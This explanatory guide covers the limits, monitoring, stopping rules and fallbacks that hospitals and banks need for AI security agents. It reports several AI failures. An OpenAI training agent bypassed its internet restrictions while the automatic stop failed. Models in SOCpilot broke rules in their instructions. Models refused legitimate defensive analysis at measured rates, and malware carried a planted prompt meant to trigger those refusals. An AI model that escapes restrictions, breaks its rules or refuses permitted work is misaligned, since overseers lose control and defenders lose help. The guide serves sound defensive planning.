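Whoever decides how much to delegate to a tool has to keep reviewing that decision once the tool is live, because the model, the network and the attackers all change. The organisation needs limits on what the tool may do alone, measures that show when its performance is declining, a rule for withdrawing its authority, and a plan for working without it. The organisation may need that plan without warning. In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer on the same day. In July and October, AI models refused to help defenders analyse attacks on their own systems.

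### Limits before the tool acts alone

Suppose the hypothetical hospital has tested an agent and wants it to protect the file server at night without waiting for the on-call manager. Ordinary software outside the language model should enforce each limit on the agent, because the models in *SOCpilot* often broke rules in their instructions.

The hospital starts with a list of permitted actions. On the file server, the agent may stop the process that is rewriting files, end the backup account's session there, and block the billing computer from connecting. Anything else, including isolating the server, still needs the manager's approval. A list of forbidden actions would be weaker, because a product update can add actions that the list doesn't cover. Microsoft, for example, has added device isolation to the actions that Defender takes automatically.

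The next limit is a list of systems that the agent may not touch at all, such as the medication server. Microsoft lets customers exclude accounts, devices and IP addresses from Defender's automatic responses. According to trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview*, a blog post that quotes Microsoft's documentation, the trial version of automatic isolation covers only workstations, but servers can still be subject to a separate "contain" action. That action blocks communication with a device, so it could cut the emergency department off from radiology reports just as isolation would. An excluded server also gets no automatic response to an attack, so an alert there should trigger an immediate phone call to someone.

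The hourly cap should count the systems an action affects, not the commands the agent sends. Disabling the backup account takes one command but affects many servers. The hospital might let the agent act on ten laptops and one server an hour, which would allow it to protect the file server but not disable the account.

Blocks should expire unless a person renews them, so that a forgotten block doesn't keep the billing office from reaching the server. But an attacker can wait for a block to end. In the hospital case, the manager responded 21 minutes after the alert, so a 30-minute block would have left nine minutes. If the manager had taken 40 minutes, the attacker could have encrypted another 3,000 files after it expired. The hospital should base the expiry time on its slowest response in drills and have the system phone a second person before the block ends.

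Staff also need a tested way to undo each action. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains how to release a device or re-enable an account from a page that lists automatic actions. The hospital has to check that the night analyst has permission to do this and that the radiology system saves reports normally afterwards. It also needs another way to undo the action in case the portal is unavailable, such as a network engineer who can remove the block by hand. Jain's *Microsoft Outage Hit More Than Outlook* reports that users had trouble loading Defender's portal during a Microsoft outage in November 2026.

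Finally, the record should let an outsider reconstruct the decision. A good test is whether an investigator who was not on shift can use it to explain why the agent acted. For the file server, the record would include the alert, the agent's searches and their results, its stated reason, the model version, the limits in force, the command, and the time someone undid it. The record should also show side effects. Microsoft publishes log searches that list the activity Defender blocked after it contained a device or an account, and a similar search would show whether radiographers lost access.

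### The tool's own access

An agent that can disable accounts and disconnect computers is a valuable target, because anyone who gained control of it could shut down parts of the hospital or make the agent ignore an intrusion. The agent therefore needs its own account, with only the permissions on its list and no power to change its limits or delete its log. KPMG's *Navigating the next era of healthcare cyber risk* (2026) advises healthcare organisations to govern such accounts as strictly as employees' accounts.

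Attackers can also interfere with a tool without controlling it. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) describes a Russia-aligned group that typically targets transport and energy. The group put text in its malicious code that, according to the security company ESET, was meant to trigger an AI model's safeguards and stop it from analysing the code. If a tool refuses or fails to finish an investigation, the alert should stay open and go to a person.

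### What to watch

Each of these measures can warn of trouble, and each can mislead. The figures are invented.

| Measure | Warning sign at the hospital | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed actions | Staff undo four of 20 blocks in a month, up from one | Staff also remove correct blocks once a server is clean |
| Reopened alerts | Three alerts that the tool closed turn out to belong to one attack | Nobody reopens an alert about an attack that nobody has found |
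| Disagreement with analysts | It rises from 5 to 12 per cent | The analysts may be wrong, or may have seen the tool's answer first |
| Time to undo | The typical time rises from six minutes to 25 | An average hides the one night when nobody could do it |
| Refusals and failed requests | The tool leaves one investigation in ten unfinished | Attackers can cause refusals deliberately |
| Number of actions | The tool does nothing for two weeks | The fortnight may simply have been quiet |

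The team should keep separate figures for each version of the tool, but monthly counts are too small to be very informative soon after an update. If staff reverse two of 100 actions before an update and six of 100 after it, chance could easily explain the difference. Replaying 50 old cases through both versions is quicker. If the new version decides five of them differently, a reviewer can examine those five the same day.

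### How failures in live use came to light

The best-documented recent failures involve Microsoft's security products, probably because they are so widely used that the press reports their faults. The reports do not attribute any of these failures to language models, but they are still useful examples of how automated security tools fail in live use and who notices the faults.

In February 2026, a new rule for detecting malicious links began quarantining legitimate email, according to Geo News' *Microsoft's email security update sparks global communication issues*. In May, Defender flagged two valid DigiCert root certificates as severe malware and removed them. Computers use these certificates to check that websites and software are genuine. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that the malware alerts alarmed users, who thought their computers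 were infected. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) describes a classification error in September that blocked ordinary Google links.

In these three cases the mistake got in people's way, so they had reason to complain. The fault was less obvious in the fourth case, where Defender's scans began to crash in August and administrators first suspected existing infections. They identified the fault when scans they started on other machines also crashed, according to SC Media's *Microsoft Defender bug causing crashes resolved*.

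Complaints will reveal many cases where an AI tool blocks legitimate activity but almost no missed attacks, because wrongly closing an alert about a real attack inconveniences nobody at first. A hospital that relies on complaints will therefore tend to overestimate its triage tool. To find missed attacks, it has to keep checking a sample of closed alerts and staging simulated attacks after launch. A harmless test alert every hour would also show whether the tool is running.

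### A rule for stopping

The bank in the earlier example allowed its tool to isolate 250 branch servers without approval, on the assumption that at most 1 per cent of the isolations would be wrong. At that rate it should expect about 2.5 wrong ones. If errors are independent, the chance of seven or more is approximately

1 − e^−2.5 × (1 + 2.5 + 2.5²/2! + … + 2.5⁶/6!) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 per cent. Seven wrong isolations would therefore be very bad luck for a tool as good as the bank believed. The more likely explanation is that the tool is worse, so at the seventh error the bank should return it to recommending only, without waiting for the 250th isolation.

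| True error rate | Chance of seven or more errors in 250 actions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 2% | 24% |
| 3% | 62% |
| 5% | 97% |

The rule almost always catches a fivefold rise in errors but misses a doubling about three times in four. Stopping at the fifth error would catch a doubling 56 per cent of the time but would also stop a sound tool 11 per cent of the time. The bank's choice should depend on what it loses when the tool stops. If analysts can take over the isolations with a short delay, the bank can use a stricter rule.

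At four a week, reaching 250 isolations would take more than a year, so the bank also needs an earlier check. A sound tool would be about as unlikely to make three or more errors in its first 50 isolations as seven or more in 250. Repeating the check on every batch of 50 would stop a sound tool about 7 per cent of the time over 250 isolations, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

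The bank's loss budget of $50,000 is a separate limit. Three wrong isolations would exceed it, costing $60,000, and a tool with an error rate of 1 per cent has a 46 per cent chance of making at least three. The tool should therefore pause after the third error while managers decide whether to approve more money, which they could reasonably do. After seven errors, they should not approve more until someone has found the cause and tested the correction. For the medication server, a single wrong isolation is enough reason to stop the tool.

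The mechanism for stopping a tool has to work. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the automatic stop failed, which left people unsure whether the run should end. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In that time, a tool limited to isolating ten computers an hour could disconnect 25.

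The hospital should therefore be able to cut off the agent's access through a control outside the agent, and should practise doing so. Any analyst on shift should be allowed to do this without asking permission, but only managers should be able to restore access.

### When the supplier withdraws or restricts the model

A supplier or a government can also withdraw a tool. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the company was disabling both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

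am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, describes what users saw. Open Fable 5 sessions ended in an error, and programs that sent requests to the model stopped getting answers. New sessions in Anthropic's own products switched to another model.

Cyber defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which was reserved for vetted users, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the suspension, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). Two weeks after the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the group comprised around 100 US organisations and that wider access began on 1 July,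 19 days after the order.

The suspension probably had little effect on incident response. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for most security teams to build it into their work. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes losses to the search for software flaws, such as the 271 that Mozilla found in Firefox with an earlier Mythos model. Unlike stopping ransomware, that work can often wait three weeks. There seems to be no public case of a hospital, bank or energy company whose response to an attack failed because of the suspension. A similar order a year after launch could do much more harm.

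OpenAI's pause in September probably did not affect defenders. The company paused training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, and "inference with tool-use" could describe a customer's response agent. But the pause followed a training incident, and *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) mentions no customers losing service. Days later, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns about it, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). A bank whose plans depended on that model would have had to keep using its old one. OpenAI expects to pause again as AI develops, so a customer should ask in advance whether a future pause could cover its tool.

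Refusals by AI models have done more direct harm. Besides the Hugging Face case, they affected OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, during an attack in October. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* reports that the attackers kept trying to get in over 48 hours, and that AI models stopped helping when the team asked them to analyse malicious code. OpenCode later joined an OpenAI programme that gives vetted defenders less restricted models, and its co-founder says this improved the investigation. A hospital should apply for such access before an incident.

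Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, reports on 2,390 requests from student teams defending live systems in a US competition. Models refused 12.2 per cent of all requests, 18.9 per cent of those about incident response and 34.3 per cent of those about malware, but none of those about log analysis. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the paper behind his article, found that models refused more often when users said they had authorisation.

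An analyst can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working alone may not be able to. If an agent makes ten requests during an incident and each has an 18.9 per cent chance of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal is 88 per cent. Refusals probably cluster in particular incidents, so the true chance is lower, and newer models may behave differently. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) therefore recommends that security teams measure their models' refusal rates and prepare a fallback. Bianco works for the research arm of Cisco, which sells security products, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

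The hospital should treat the loss of its tool as an incident and have a playbook for it, including an alert when the model stops responding, refuses requests or changes. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the tool should go back to only recommending actions until the hospital has tested the replacement.

### When many organisations depend on one model

Suppose 20 banks each lose their AI tool on one day in 200. If the tools use different models and fail independently, the banks will almost never all lose them on the same day. If all 20 use the same model, they could lose it together about twice a year. Each bank is without its tool for the same number of days either way, but with a shared model they all need replacement analysts at once. A firm that could lend staff to one bank wouldn't have enough for all 20. Attackers can also learn about the outage from the news.

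A second product offers little protection if it shares the first one's weak point. Microsoft's November outage affected email as well as the tools that check links, hold suspicious messages and show security teams what is happening, though Jain notes that Microsoft's disclosures do not show that attackers exploited it. *Microsoft 365 Outage Cause* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company traced the outage to a months-old Windows defect and failures in recovery. Two AI developers may not be independent either. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, around the time of the Fable suspension, the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

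KPMG advises healthcare organisations to treat dependence on a single supplier as a design flaw and to arrange a replacement. That is reasonable for a large bank, but a second AI tool needs its own tests, permissions and trained staff, so a small hospital would probably get more protection from fixed playbooks and analysts who can work without AI. Financial supervisors and health authorities could ask each organisation which models its main tool and its fallback use, since a bank can't see how many others have chosen the same ones.

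### A night without the AI

TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* recommends tabletop exercises and business continuity planning to prepare for AI incidents. To prepare for losing a tool, the hospital should also practise working without it. It could restage the 02:10 attack on a copy of the file server, with one analyst on shift and the AI switched off. A second team would monitor the real alerts with the tool running, so that the hospital doesn't miss a real attack during the exercise.

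The organisers would set the standard beforehand, for example that the analyst must find all three affected servers and reach the manager within 30 minutes. They would record whether the analyst can still write SIEM searches by hand, whether the phone list is current, and whether anyone can undo a block without the supplier's portal. In a second run, they would switch the AI off halfway through the investigation, as could happen if the tool refused to continue. This run may well be harder, because the analyst has to work out which of the tool's findings to trust.

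The exercise should also include the night's ordinary alerts. If the hospital receives 300 in an eight-hour shift and an analyst can check 12 an hour, one analyst will check 96 and leave 204 unchecked. Checking them all would take 25 hours of work, or just over three analysts. Before the hospital cuts the night shift because of the tool's results, it should decide whether to pay for people on call, arrange help from another provider, or accept that for one night it will check only the alerts about servers.
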